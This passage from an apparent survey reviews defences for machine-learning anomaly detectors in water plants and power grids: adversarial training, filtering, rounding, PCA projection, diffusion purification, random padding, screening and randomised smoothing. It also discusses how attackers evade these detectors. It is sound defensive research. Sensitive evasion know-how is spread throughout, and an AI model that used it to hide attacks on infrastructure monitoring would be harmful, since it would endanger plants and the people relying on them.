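The training attack, with a step size of 0.0000007, may also have been too weak for the detector to learn much from it. If the undefended detector's average evasion distance were spread evenly over all 51 features, each would move by about 0.09, which would take more than 100,000 such steps. The perturbations in training were therefore probably far smaller than those in the test. A method that needs less computation because it replaces PGD with random noise gave similarly mixed results. F1 on clean data was 0.668 for the undefended model and 0.678 for the adversarially trained one, a difference that Flatscher and colleagues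 attribute to chance.

### A mask generator in place of PGD

Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, train an LSTM autoencoder together with a second LSTM, the mask generator, which learns to produce the perturbations. For each window, the generator outputs a mask M with one number between 0 and 1 for each time step. The mask mixes the window X with a baseline B, which is each sensor's average over the window:

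X̃ = M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ B

Where M is 1, the readings stay as they are. Where M is 0, every sensor shows its average. The two networks take turns learning. If A(X) is the reconstruction error, the generator minimises

L_G = −A(X̃) + λ‖M‖₁

and the detector minimises

L_D = A(X) + γ · A(X̃)

Here ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. The generator learns to produce masks that make a normal window look anomalous, and the detector learns to keep its error low on both versions of the window.

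Hojjati and Armanfard say the λ term keeps the perturbation short. The published formula does the opposite, because a small ‖M‖₁ means averages replace most of the window. A penalty on 1 − M would match their description.

Minimising both terms of the detector's loss lowers its error on normal data, but neither term keeps its error on attacks high. The detector also has to reproduce the masked window rather than the clean one, so training could just rescale the scores, as in the tank example. The autoencoder's narrow middle layer is the main obstacle to this rescaling.

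Hojjati and Armanfard constrain the network's weights so that the score can change by at most K per unit of total input change, which could limit evasion. To hide an attack window that scores s against a threshold T, an attacker must change the readings by a total of at least (s − T)/K. But they report neither K nor the margin s − T, and both are needed because scaling down all the scores would shrink them by the same factor.

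ARTA improves detection on clean data. Hojjati and Armanfard measured VUS-PR, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and allows for small timing errors. The average over ten datasets was 0.40 for the full method, 0.29 with a generator that does not adapt to the detector, and 0.23 for the LSTM autoencoder alone. Convolutional networks did almost as well as LSTMs, at 0.39. On GECCO, a drinking-water dataset, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.20. Principal component analysis, a much simpler linear method, also scored 0.20.

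The weight γ needs careful tuning. The average score peaked at 0.40 with γ = 0.1 and fell to 0.27 with γ = 10,000, because at that weight the detector trains almost entirely on masked windows and doesn't learn what clean windows look like.

For the robustness tests, Hojjati and Armanfard added three kinds of noise to the test data:

- salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces 1% to 20% of the values with extreme ones
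- coloured noise, in which each error partly carries over to the next time step, so the signal drifts
- ordinary Gaussian noise.

ARTA's scores fell more slowly than those of the three comparison methods. Coloured noise did the most damage to all the methods.

These results show stability under corruption, which matters in a plant with ageing sensors, but they are not evidence about evasion. The noise is random, affects normal and anomalous periods alike, and is not optimised to lower the detector's score. A test of evasion would run sign-reversed PGD on the anomalous windows and compare recall with and without the mask generator at the same false-alarm rate.

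### Predictors that adapt to the attack

A detector that predicts the next reading can also miss a sustained attack. Once an attack has lasted a few minutes, abnormal readings fill the input window. The network may then predict more of the same, which removes the prediction error that the detector relies on. Madabhushi and Dewri (2025), in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, call this over-generalisation.

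They studied attacks in which someone switches on many hijacked household devices at once to destabilise the grid. The meters still report true consumption during these attacks. The detector predicts a household's next reading from the previous 60, then divides the prediction error by the average of all earlier errors. They compared an LSTM, a CNN-LSTM (convolutional layers followed by an LSTM) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no recurrence or convolution.

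When Madabhushi and Dewri added up to 50 kW to the input, the MLP's predictions rose as high as 50 kW, the LSTM's rose to about 14 kW, and the CNN-LSTM's stayed below about 8 kW. During a three-hour attack of 12 kW, the MLP soon predicted the higher consumption, and the detector missed the attack.

Their training method perturbs only the last reading in the window:

x′(t−1) = x(t−1) − ε · sign(∇J)

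J is the squared prediction error. The perturbation size ε is between 4 and 13 kW, about what one or more large appliances draw. Any readings that become negative are set to zero. The training procedure perturbs 5% of the training windows this way and keeps the true next reading as the target.

The minus sign means that the change is chosen to lower the error, as in evasion. But a step of 4 kW or more will usually overshoot, since the prediction for a normal minute is rarely wrong by that much. In effect, the network learns that a sudden jump in the last reading should not move the forecast. After training, the predictions of the LSTM and the MLP stayed below 5 kW, so a sustained attack of 12 kW leaves a large error. The clean target therefore helps the defender, as it did with the digit 8.

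Madabhushi and Dewri trained all the models on data from one household in the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. They tested the models on that household, on one in Mexico and, with hourly readings, on one in Norway. Each test set had 2,000 versions, with between 1 and 100 kW added to between 5% and 100% of the readings. The table gives recall and false-alarm rate in per cent. BIM, the basic iterative method, is FGSM repeated in small steps.

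| Model and training | UCI | Mexico | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, undefended | 51.4 / 44.1 | 51.9 / 44.2 | 51.2 / 46.3 |
| LSTM, FGSM | 95.1 / 12.2 | 95.3 / 12.6 | 95.4 / 14.6 |
| LSTM, BIM | 45.2 / 18.7 | 45.7 / 19.0 | 50.8 / 22.0 |
| LSTM, PGD | 55.7 / 38.7 | 58.1 / 36.8 | 59.0 / 47.8 |
| CNN-LSTM, undefended | 96.4 / 5.9 | 96.7 / 6.9 | 97.3 / 5.5 |
| CNN-LSTM, PGD | 96.3 / 5.3 | 96.7 / 6.4 | 96.7 / 6.0 |
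| MLP, undefended | 55.3 / 48.4 | 56.0 / 48.5 | 54.1 / 49.8 |
| MLP, FGSM | 98.6 / 5.0 | 99.0 / 7.9 | 99.5 / 4.8 |

The undefended LSTM and MLP are little better than chance, flagging attack readings only slightly more often than normal ones. FGSM training corrects this on all three datasets. The undefended CNN-LSTM does not have this problem on average, and FGSM training hardly changes its results. Choosing a better architecture would have helped about as much as adversarial training.

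The averages include many easy cases, since a simple limit on household load would catch attacks that add 50 or 100 kW. Among attacks that added less than 20 kW to more than 70% of the readings, FGSM training raised the LSTM's recall from 50% to 94% and cut false alarms from 52% to 5%. It raised the CNN-LSTM's recall only from 61% to 63% and increased false alarms from 36% to 41%.

Surprisingly, FGSM helped the LSTM much more than BIM or PGD did, but a second experiment suggests that the gap depends heavily on the training run. Madabhushi and Dewri trained 11 further models of each type on successive three-month periods, and the LSTM's average precision was 0.77 with FGSM and 0.75 with BIM, compared with 0.59 undefended. Random jumps of 4 to 13 kW worked nearly as well as gradient-based ones for the MLP, though they made the CNN-LSTM worse. The gradient may add little, since in this method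 it determines only whether the last reading goes up or down.

The false-alarm rates would probably be higher in ordinary use than in the table. The thresholds were set at the 70th percentile of validation scores for the LSTM and the 80th for the other two models, so 30% and 20% of normal readings, respectively, exceed them. At one reading a minute, that is 432 or 288 false alarms a day per household. The rates in the table may be lower because attacks raise the average past error, which reduces every later score.

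Attacks that grew gradually were harder to detect. The FGSM-trained LSTM caught 84% to 88% of the attack readings, and the MLP 78% to 81%. Madabhushi and Dewri chose all of these attacks in advance. An attacker who adjusted the timing and size of the extra load to suit the trained predictor might do considerably better.

### A second detector as the attacker's limit

All the methods so far either limit the perturbation to a chosen size or leave it unlimited. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, instead let the attacker make any change that a separate detector does not flag. They attack Spacetime, a model that predicts a customer's electricity use 12 hours ahead from the last 84 hours. Spacetime is a deep state-space model, which carries a hidden state forward with a learned linear update and mixes the results through nonlinear layers.

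Anand and Pappas first train the forecaster on clean data. They then compute attacks on 1,000 windows, about 3% of the training data, by moving each input step by step in the direction that increases the forecast error. When a step would trigger the detector, the algorithm discards it and stops. Finally, they fine-tune the forecaster on the perturbed inputs with the clean future values as targets. In one version, the detector is a convolutional autoencoder whose threshold gives four or five false alarms a month.

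This ties the attack budget to a threshold the operator already controls. A stricter threshold leaves the attacker less room but causes more false alarms. A water plant could use its rule checkers in the same way.

The evidence for the training itself is weaker. The paper gives no error under attack for the original electricity forecaster, so there is nothing to compare the fine-tuned one with. It does so for three other datasets, as mean absolute error:

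| Dataset | Clean, original | Clean, fine-tuned | Attacked, original | Attacked, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0127 | 0.0692 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 |

The error under attack fell by 5%, 16% and 3%. But on river flow and births, the clean error fell by at least as much, so most of the gain could come from the additional training. The attack raised the original river forecaster's error by 1.44 and the fine-tuned forecaster's error by 2.75. Fine-tuning a second copy on clean data for the same number of steps would show how much of the gain comes from additional training alone.

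The gradient attack was also weak. In tests with a different detector, which monitors the forecast error, it raised the original births forecaster's error only from 379.1 to 379.5. Rescaling the input, which doesn't require the model, raised it to 922.4. Training against the gradient attack therefore gives little evidence of whether a model can resist rescaling.

Forecast error also does not measure attack detection. The second detector in this design never learns from the attacks, and the paper does not measure whether fine-tuning the forecaster makes hidden attacks easier to find. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024) has the same gap. It reports a 72% reduction in error for an LSTM that forecasts household power use but tests no detector.

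### Training on invented attacks

The most direct way to train against evasion without attack data is to create artificial attacks. Developers can alter normal windows to make them anomalous, perturb the results to lower their anomaly scores, and train the detector to keep those scores high. *Exploiting Autoencoder's Weakness to Generate Pseudo Anomalies* (2024) describes a similar method, which searches for artificial anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs well and adds them to the training data.

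Outlier exposure means adding outside examples of anomalies to the training data. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) combined it with adversarial training for images and found that the added examples must be close to the normal data. In a simplified version of the paper's argument, normal windows score around 0 and real attacks around 4. If the added examples lie at 4, the best boundary is at 2, and an attacker has to move a real attack by 2 to cross it. If they lie at 6, the boundary moves to 3 and a change of 1 is enough. If they lie at 10, the boundary is at 5 and the detector misses real attacks even when they are unperturbed.

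The examples also need to be varied. A detector trained only on tank levels that are too high may learn nothing about levels that are too low. Mirzaei and colleagues varied their examples with a text-guided image generator, which has no obvious equivalent for plant data. A simulator, or small offsets and delays applied to each sensor in turn, could provide the variety instead.

The closest test on sensor-like data comes from medicine. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) added adversarial samples to the training data of anomaly detectors for patient records. Recall rose by an average of 16.2% against black-box attackers but only 3.9% against white-box ones. The study also restricted training to patients with the most regular data, so the adversarial samples account for only part of the gain. A fair test of a plant detector would apply sign-reversed PGD to recorded attacks of a kind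 that the invented attacks do not imitate.

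## Filtering, rounding, reconstructing and screening the input

An input defence changes or checks the data before the detector reads them, without altering the detector's weights. Some can protect a detector that the plant cannot retrain. The PLCs still receive the raw readings, so a filter that distorts the signal affects detection but not control.

The perturbation and the evidence of the attack arrive in the same readings, so each method needs a rule for telling them apart, such as how fast a signal changes or how well it agrees with other signals. If the evidence of the attack also breaks the rule, the defence removes it along with the perturbation.

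### Moving averages and median filters

A moving average replaces each reading with the mean of the last k readings. A median filter sorts those k readings and takes the middle one. Both are meant to remove brief perturbations.

In this invented example, a pressure sensor normally reads 3.0 bar and the detector raises an alarm above 4.0 bar. In second 2, an attacker adds 0.6 bar to one reading. In seconds 7 and 8, a false command shuts a valve abruptly and the pressure actually surges.

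| Second | Reported (bar) | Five-step average | Five-step median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.0 |
| 2 (perturbation) | 3.6 | 3.12 | 3.0 |
| 3 to 6 | 3.0 | 3.12 | 3.0 |
| 7 (real attack) | 4.8 | 3.36 | 3.0 |
| 8 (real attack) | 4.8 | 3.72 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.72 | 3.0 |

The median filter removes the perturbation completely, but it also removes the surge, because two high readings out of five never reach the middle of the sorted list. The average spreads the surge out and keeps it below 4.0 bar. The alarm would have sounded in second 7 without a filter, but it does not sound with either one.

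If the surge lasted one second longer, the median would jump to 4.8 bar in second 9, two seconds late. In general, a k-step median erases any change that lasts (k − 1)/2 readings or fewer, and delays longer changes by (k − 1)/2 readings. For k = 5, that is two seconds on SWaT but two hours on BATADAL's hourly log. Keeping only some of the readings can also hide short changes. Kravchik and Shabtai sampled SWaT every five seconds, mainly to prevent overfitting, and an attack shorter than five seconds can fall between two samples.

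Average and median filters suit different perturbations. If a perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε, a five-step average shrinks it to a fifth of its size. A five-step median doesn't shrink it at all on a steady signal, because three of the five readings are always shifted in the same direction and the median is one of them. The median is better for pumps and valves because it always returns a state that the log can contain, whereas an average gives a value such as 0.4 for a pump that has just switched on.

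Neither filter removes a constant offset or a slow drift. If a false tank level climbs by 0.5 mm per second, the output of a five-step filter lags it by only 1 mm. Attackers who stay within a rate limit send smooth signals like this, so filters work best against jagged perturbations that a feasible attack would not contain. If a filter produces a large gain in a test, the evaluator should check whether the test attack was unrealistically jagged.

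### Rounding

Rounding replaces each reading with the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Image researchers call this feature squeezing, because it squeezes many possible values into a few. Rounding should remove perturbations much smaller than the step. With a step of 10 mm, a level of 523.4 mm becomes 520 mm whether or not an attacker adds 0.4 mm.

Rounding can enlarge a change to a reading near a rounding boundary. A level of 524.8 mm also rounds to 520 mm, but adding 0.4 mm makes it round to 530 mm, so the 0.4 mm change becomes 10 mm, 25 times larger. If the readings are spread evenly between the multiples of 10, adding 0.4 mm to each pushes 4% of them over a boundary and moves those by 10 mm, so the average change is still 0.4 mm. Rounding therefore helps when normal readings stay well away from the boundaries, as pump and valve states do. It restores a pump state of 0.9 to 1 and so removes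 perturbations that could not occur in a real log anyway.

Rounding adds almost no computing time, but it hides slow changes. Jia and colleagues describe an attack that raises a reported tank level by 1 mm per second until the pump runs the tank dry. After rounding to 10 mm, the reported level can stay constant for up to ten seconds and then jump by 10 mm. A detector that predicts the next reading has to treat such jumps as normal, which makes it less sensitive to real ones.

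Rounding also interferes with robustness testing. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no gradient through it. This effect, called gradient masking, makes the detector appear robust even though inputs that fool it still exist.

### Projection onto principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which normal data vary most. The defence keeps the strongest of these directions, as the columns of a matrix V, and discards everything else in the input:

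x̂ = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the normal data. The projection should remove perturbations that disturb the usual relations between signals. If a perturbation points in a random direction and the defence keeps half of the components, about half of the perturbation's squared length remains, so its length falls by only about 29%.

Many attacks also disturb the relations between signals. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe normally agree, so the defence keeps only the direction in which they rise and fall together. If an attacker falsifies one of them so that they read 3 and 1 litres per second, the projection changes the readings to 2 and 2, removing the disagreement that would have revealed the attack.

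Kravchik and Shabtai's results show how much evidence a projection can discard. They used PCA as a detector, raising an alarm when the gap between x and x̂ was large. The defence would discard that gap. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Detector | SWaT | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, best version | 0.879 | 0.875 | 0.683 |
| 1D-CNN | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.714 |
| Autoencoder | 0.844 | 0.919 | 0.750 |

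A detector that uses only the discarded part performs about as well as the neural networks. The scores are probably too high, because Kravchik and Shabtai left out signals whose distribution differed between the training and test data, but all three methods benefit from that. PCA is also fast enough that its delay is negligible. Using the projection as a second detector is safer than using it to clean the input.

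### Denoising autoencoders

A denoising autoencoder learns to recover a clean window from a copy with added noise. It sits in front of the detector and passes on its reconstruction, which should remove perturbations that resemble the noise it was trained on. It adds the delay of one pass through a small network, but no wait for more data if it uses the same window as the detector.

The risk depends on the training data. An autoencoder trained only on normal windows tends to turn any input into something normal, as the one trained on the digit 8 turned a 1 into an 8. This helps when a large reconstruction error triggers the alarm, but it erases the attack when the autoencoder sits in front of a classifier. Training on recorded attack windows as well reduces the problem for known attacks, though the autoencoder may still turn a new kind of attack into a familiar pattern, possibly a normal one.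 Developers can limit the loss of information by also giving the detector the reconstruction error.

Kravchik and Shabtai instead added noise to the detector's own input, as part of the evasion test described earlier, in which the PLC and the detector received the same false readings. In one of the 18 SWaT attacks tested, a falsely high level reading causes the plant to drain a tank. Once the detector modelled a second signal, the attacker had to move the false level back towards normal to evade it, so the tank would no longer have drained. Autoencoder detectors behaved the same way.

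Kravchik and Shabtai say that adding noise to the input increased robustness further, because the noise during the attack differs from the noise the attacker used when optimising the readings. They give no figures for this. An attacker could optimise the readings over many samples of the noise instead of one.

Erba and Tippenhauer replied that the test had weakened the attacker from the earlier work by Erba and colleagues. That attacker could send one set of readings to the PLC and another to the detector. Kravchik and Shabtai had defended their choice as more realistic because sensors are often spread over a large area while the PLC is in a guarded building.

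Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different plants. The protection in Kravchik and Shabtai's test came mostly from the shared readings rather than the noise. Citing their result for another plant requires showing that no intruder could reach the link between its PLCs and the supervisory system.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove noise in many small steps. To purify an input x₀, the defence first adds random noise z:

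x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

As the step count t rises, ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 towards 0, so a larger t means more noise. The model then removes the noise in t steps. The noise should mask the perturbation, and the reconstruction should return a typical input without it. If t is too small, some of the perturbation remains, but if t is too large, the noise also destroys the differences between normal traffic and attacks.

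*Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection* (Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two public network-traffic datasets, UNSW-NB15 and the older NSL-KDD. On UNSW-NB15, FGSM at ε = 0.03 reduced the detector's accuracy from 86% to 2%. Purification with t = 44 raised it to 78%, but lowered accuracy on clean data to 80%. The paper does not report how much of this loss on clean data came from missed attacks and how much from false alarms.

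The best accuracy fell slightly as the budget grew, from 79.8% at ε = 0.01 to 76.3% at ε = 0.05. Accuracy varied more between attack algorithms than between budgets. DeepFool, which searches for the nearest point where the model's output changes, was the easiest to undo. The table gives accuracy after purification, in per cent.

| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3 | 80.4 |
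| JSMA | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| BIM | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| FGSM | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 73.9 | 75.8 |

These figures are optimistic because each one uses the t that gave the highest accuracy on the perturbed test data. On UNSW-NB15, the best t was 17 for Carlini–Wagner but about 46 for FGSM. An operator has to choose one value without knowing which attack will come.

Merzouk and colleagues suggest a guide for this choice. They found that the best total noise variance was close to 0.03, the same number as ε, and concluded that the right amount of noise depends on the perturbation's size. This is plausible, since larger perturbations did need more steps. But the match between the numbers means little, because variance is in squared units. A variance of 0.025 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.16, about five times ε.

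Purification may be too slow for fast traffic. Each step runs a network with ten hidden layers of 960 units. Judging by the layer sizes, 44 steps need more than 250 times as much computation as the detector. Merzouk and colleagues name the amount of computation as a main obstacle to checking live traffic. A water plant that makes one decision per second has more time for each one.

The detector in this study reads one connection at a time, so the results do not show how well purification preserves patterns over time. Merzouk and colleagues also used only static attacks, computing the perturbations on the detector alone, and did not test an attacker who optimises through the purifier.

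### Padding for power-grid detectors

Padding defences add extra values to the input at random, so the attacker cannot predict exactly what the network will receive. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection*, proposed one for classifiers that detect a = Hc injections, false data that pass the residual test. Their classifier was a feed-forward network that read one set of 186 measurements at a time from a simulated IEEE 118-bus system.

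The attacker knew the network and the matrix H, and could change between 75 and 90 measurements. The attack algorithm adjusted the false data step by step until the network scored them as normal, while keeping the total injection in the form Hc. This reduced the undefended network's recall from 98.6% to between 0.9% and 18.9%, depending on the measurements and the step size.

The defence extends the m measurements to a longer input of length P by adding P − m zeros. The block of measurements starts at a random position, which the software draws anew for each input, in training as well as in use. There are P − m + 1 possible positions. If a perturbation works at only one of them, the detection rate should be

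1 − 1/(P − m + 1)

With 186 measurements and P = 205, there are 20 positions and the ideal rate is 95%. The padding removes nothing from the measurements, so it preserves all the evidence of the attack. It also adds almost no delay.

The formula assumes that a perturbation fails in every position except the one the attacker chose. Li and colleagues base this on the finding that perturbations from multi-step attacks transfer poorly between models. But an attacker who knows about the padding can search for a perturbation that works in most of the 20 positions. That search would take longer, which gives some protection because the attacker has to finish within one sampling period. Li and colleagues put that period at 2 to 4 seconds for an ordinary grid control system.

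Riya and Li (2023), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects of False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grid*, built the random padding into the network as an extra layer and reported that even large amounts of padding hardly affected normal performance. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, replaced the zeros with realistic values. A tree-based model ranks the measurements in each input by their importance to the decision. Each time the detector runs, the software draws a new random value for each unimportant measurement from that measurement's usual distribution and appends it to the input.

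Riya and colleagues tested both kinds of padding on four simulated grids with 1,000 perturbed injections. The table gives recall in per cent.

| Grid | Undefended | Zero padding | Pseudo-features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 35.1 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| 30-bus | 30.4 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
| 118-bus | 39.7 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| 300-bus | 40.0 | 95.0 | 96.1 |

Both defences raise recall by more than 50 points, but there is no evidence that pseudo-features are better than zeros. The averages are 93.9% and 93.8%, and with 1,000 samples a difference of two points could easily be chance. The comparison also lacks false-alarm rates, so part of the gain over the undefended network could come from a more sensitive detector. Detection is only slightly slower, at 0.9 milliseconds instead of 0.8, but the network has three times as many parameters and takes 35 seconds to train instead of 10.

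Riya and colleagues call their attacker white-box, but it knows only the model and the training data, not the padding. They leave adaptive attacks for future work and expect the random padding to withstand them. The design gives reason to doubt this, because pseudo-features go at the end of the input and the real measurements always stay in the same place, whereas zero padding moves them. An attacker could estimate the distributions from the training data, draw many sets of pseudo-features, and look for a perturbation that works with most of them.

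The paper also argues that padding exposes the injections to the residual test. Its proof sketch adds the pseudo-features to H as extra columns and shows that the set of undetectable injections changes. But extra columns can only enlarge this set, because an attacker can set the new entries of c to zero and use any injection that worked before. In any case, padding the detector's input does not change the residual, because the control centre computes it from the real measurements and the real H.

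### Screening with a second classifier

A screen is a second classifier trained to distinguish perturbed inputs from untouched ones. When it finds a perturbation, it raises an alarm or discards the input rather than trying to repair it. It leaves the original detector and its evidence unchanged and usually adds less than a millisecond.

Jia and colleagues trained screens for their SWaT and WADI detectors on equal numbers of original and perturbed records. The neural screen had three layers of 100 units. They trained it on one kind of noise at a time and tested it on all four kinds. The table gives the neural screen's accuracy on SWaT, where 0.50 is chance. "Sensors" means noise on the sensor values only, and "all" means the attack also changed pump and valve states.

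| Trained on | Sensors, 1% | Sensors, 10% | All, 1% | All, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Sensors, 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| All, 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| All, 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The screen trained on 10% sensor noise is nearly perfect at that level, but its F1 on 1% noise is zero, so it flagged practically none of those perturbed records. A screen trained on 1% noise also works at 10%. The screen probably places its boundary between the clean records and the perturbed ones it was trained on, so after training on 10% noise, the boundary can lie so far out that a 1% change falls on the clean side. Training data should therefore include the smallest perturbation that can still hide an attack.

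Training with small noise is not enough on its own, since accuracy fell to 0.78 when the attack also changed pumps and valves. The screens trained on "all" noise missed every attack that left pump and valve states alone, probably because they relied on changes in those states.

Some screens avoided these failures. On WADI, the neural screen trained on 10% sensor noise scored 0.99 at 1%. On SWaT, a random forest trained on 1% sensor noise scored 0.99 on all four kinds of noise, but one trained on 10% sensor noise failed at 1%, as the neural screen did on that dataset. Nobody optimised the perturbations against any of these screens, so the high scores apply only to an attacker who does not know about the screen.

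A screen also adds its own false alarms. A screen with an accuracy of 0.99 on a balanced test set could still flag 2% of clean records, or 1,728 a day at one record per second. The plant has to set the false-alarm rate for the detector and the screen together.

*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) describes a more elaborate screen for network traffic, which combines three signals: how uncertain a group of six classifiers is, how much they disagree, and how far the input lies from normal traffic. Individually, the signals had AUROCs between 0.138 and 0.549, but reversing the signal that scored 0.138 would raise its AUROC to 0.862. The low scores therefore do not prove Olukola and Rahimi's claim that no single signal is adequate. The full system, which first predicts the type of attack and then adjusts the weights of the signals, had an average AUROC of 0.942.

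The result was very different at the working threshold, which Olukola and Rahimi set to flag 10% of clean inputs. The system flagged only 2.4% of FGSM inputs and 1.8% of PGD inputs, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 10% of inputs at random. A shortcut that saves computation may be part of the reason. Inputs skip the screen when the classifiers agree and are confident, and a successful perturbation can make them agree confidently. Accuracy under the two attacks was about 94%, compared with 95% for the six classifiers alone. The system also lowered accuracy on clean data from 98.3% to 96.3%.

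For power grids, screening may be impossible in principle. Li and colleagues trained a second network to separate ordinary false injections, a = Hc, from perturbed ones, but the training never converged. They explain that a perturbed injection still has the form Hc, so the network has no consistent difference to learn.

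## Adding randomness: smoothing, changing models and certified guarantees

Random padding makes a detector's input harder to predict, but nobody has proved how large a change it withstands. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the readings themselves, and for each window the defender can calculate a distance within which changes to the readings provably cannot alter the decision. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the version of this guarantee that most later work uses in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

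### From a vote to a certified radius

Smoothing wraps an existing detector in a vote:

1. Make many copies of the window, say 1,000, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in every copy.
2. Run the detector on each copy and count the labels.
3. Report the label that wins the majority.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound p on the winning label's true share, meaning the share it would get over infinitely many copies.
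5. If p is above one half, calculate the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28. The guarantee covers every change whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is less than R.

Step 4 is necessary because 1,000 copies are only a sample. If about 930 of them get the winning label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 0.90. The number of copies also limits the radius R. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, p is only 0.993 and R is 2.46σ. With 200 copies, R is at most 1.83σ.

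The proof asks how far a change δ could lower the winning share. Cohen and colleagues showed that, among all detectors with the same p, the most fragile has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Its winning share falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, a change of length 0.2 lowers the share to 68% at worst, and a change of length 0.32 lowers it to 50%. The proof assumes nothing about the detector, so it holds for an LSTM, a CNN or a random forest.

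The formula is for two labels. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that a more general formula, which also uses the runner-up's share, never gives a smaller radius. For a classifier with several attack types, counting them all as "attack" is simpler. If 40% of the copies are labelled as a flood, 35% as a scan and 25% as normal, no single label has a majority, but the two attack labels together have 75%.

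### What the radius covers

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, R is 0.25 × 1.28 ≈ 0.32. Suppose the window has 1,500 values (60 time steps from 25 sensors), each scaled to between 0 and 1. The table spreads the radius evenly over the values that the attacker changes. The last column converts the result to millimetres for the level sensor used earlier, whose readings span 1,100 mm.

| What the attacker changes | Values | Certified change per value | On the level sensor |
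|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading | 1,500 | 0.008 | 9 mm |
| Five sensors throughout | 300 | 0.018 | 20 mm |
| One sensor throughout | 60 | 0.041 | 45 mm |
| One reading | 1 | 0.32 | 352 mm |

An attacker who changes every reading slightly needs only a little more than 0.008 per value to leave the certified region. Certifying ε = 0.1 on all 1,500 values at p = 0.90 would take a σ of about 3, which is three times each sensor's full range, and no detector could recognise an attack through that much noise. An attacker who controls only one sensor must change each of its readings about five times as much to leave the region, so the guarantee is more useful when the threat model limits the number of sensors. At the original σ and p, the guarantee never covers a falsified pump state, because switching one state from 0 to 1 for a single step is a change of length 1, which exceeds the certified radius.

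Even the modest radius in the table requires a lot of noise. A σ of 0.25 typically moves each level reading by 275 mm, and the detector has to label most of the noisy copies correctly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowered the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

The guarantee also covers only whether the label changes, not whether it is correct, so a missed attack can have a large radius. Evaluators can instead report certified recall, which is the share of attack windows that the detector flags with a radius of at least r. If the alarm rule requires three consecutive flagged windows, all three need a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more than such certificates provide, which is a security risk.

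### Noise in training, and on fewer signals

A detector trained on clean data usually handles the noise badly. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, smoothed large language models that read the features of a network connection as text. On two public datasets, models trained on clean data had a certified accuracy (the share of inputs classified correctly with a certificate) of 14% to 57%. Adding two noisy copies of each input to the training data raised this to between 68% and 100%. On a third dataset, certified accuracy stayed at 24% or below until Li used four noisy copies, which raised it to 76% for one model and 69% for the other.

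Li added noise only to the features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as the sizes of outgoing packets. A plant could similarly add noise only to the sensors behind an exposed PLC. The other signals stay clean, which gives the detector more information, but the certificate doesn't cover changes to them.

Adding noise only to the controllable features appeared to raise certified accuracy by up to 72 percentage points compared with adding it to every feature, but most of that gain came from matching the training noise to the noise in use. The models in that comparison had trained with noise on the controllable features alone. When Li trained the comparison models with noise on every feature, the advantage on one dataset shrank to between 4 and 19 points. Noise on an equal number of randomly chosen features did about as well on average as noise on the controllable ones. The choice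 of features still determines which attackers the certificate covers.

Li's results are better than a plant operator should expect, because Li's inputs contain few values. On the two easier datasets, Li certified between 55% and 100% of inputs at ε = 0.05. Changing each of d values by up to ε produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most ε√d. For ε = 0.05, this maximum is 0.19 for the 14 controllable features in one of Li's datasets, but 1.94 for a plant window with 1,500 values. The same σ would give a certified radius far below 1.94, and even covering only the five sensors in the table would require a radius of 0.87.

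### Smoothing without a certificate

A smoothed detector may also withstand attacks beyond its certified radius, but this can only be established by testing. Hoque and colleagues tested a smoothed random forest on the power-grid recordings described earlier. The attacker queried the detector itself and changed each physical measurement by up to 0.1 standard deviations. Macro-F1 fell from 0.96 on clean data to 0.67 without a defence and to 0.80 with smoothing at σ = 0.10.

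The smoothed forest raised a false alarm in 9.1% of normal windows. With half-second windows, that is about one false alarm every 5.5 seconds, far more than a control room could handle.

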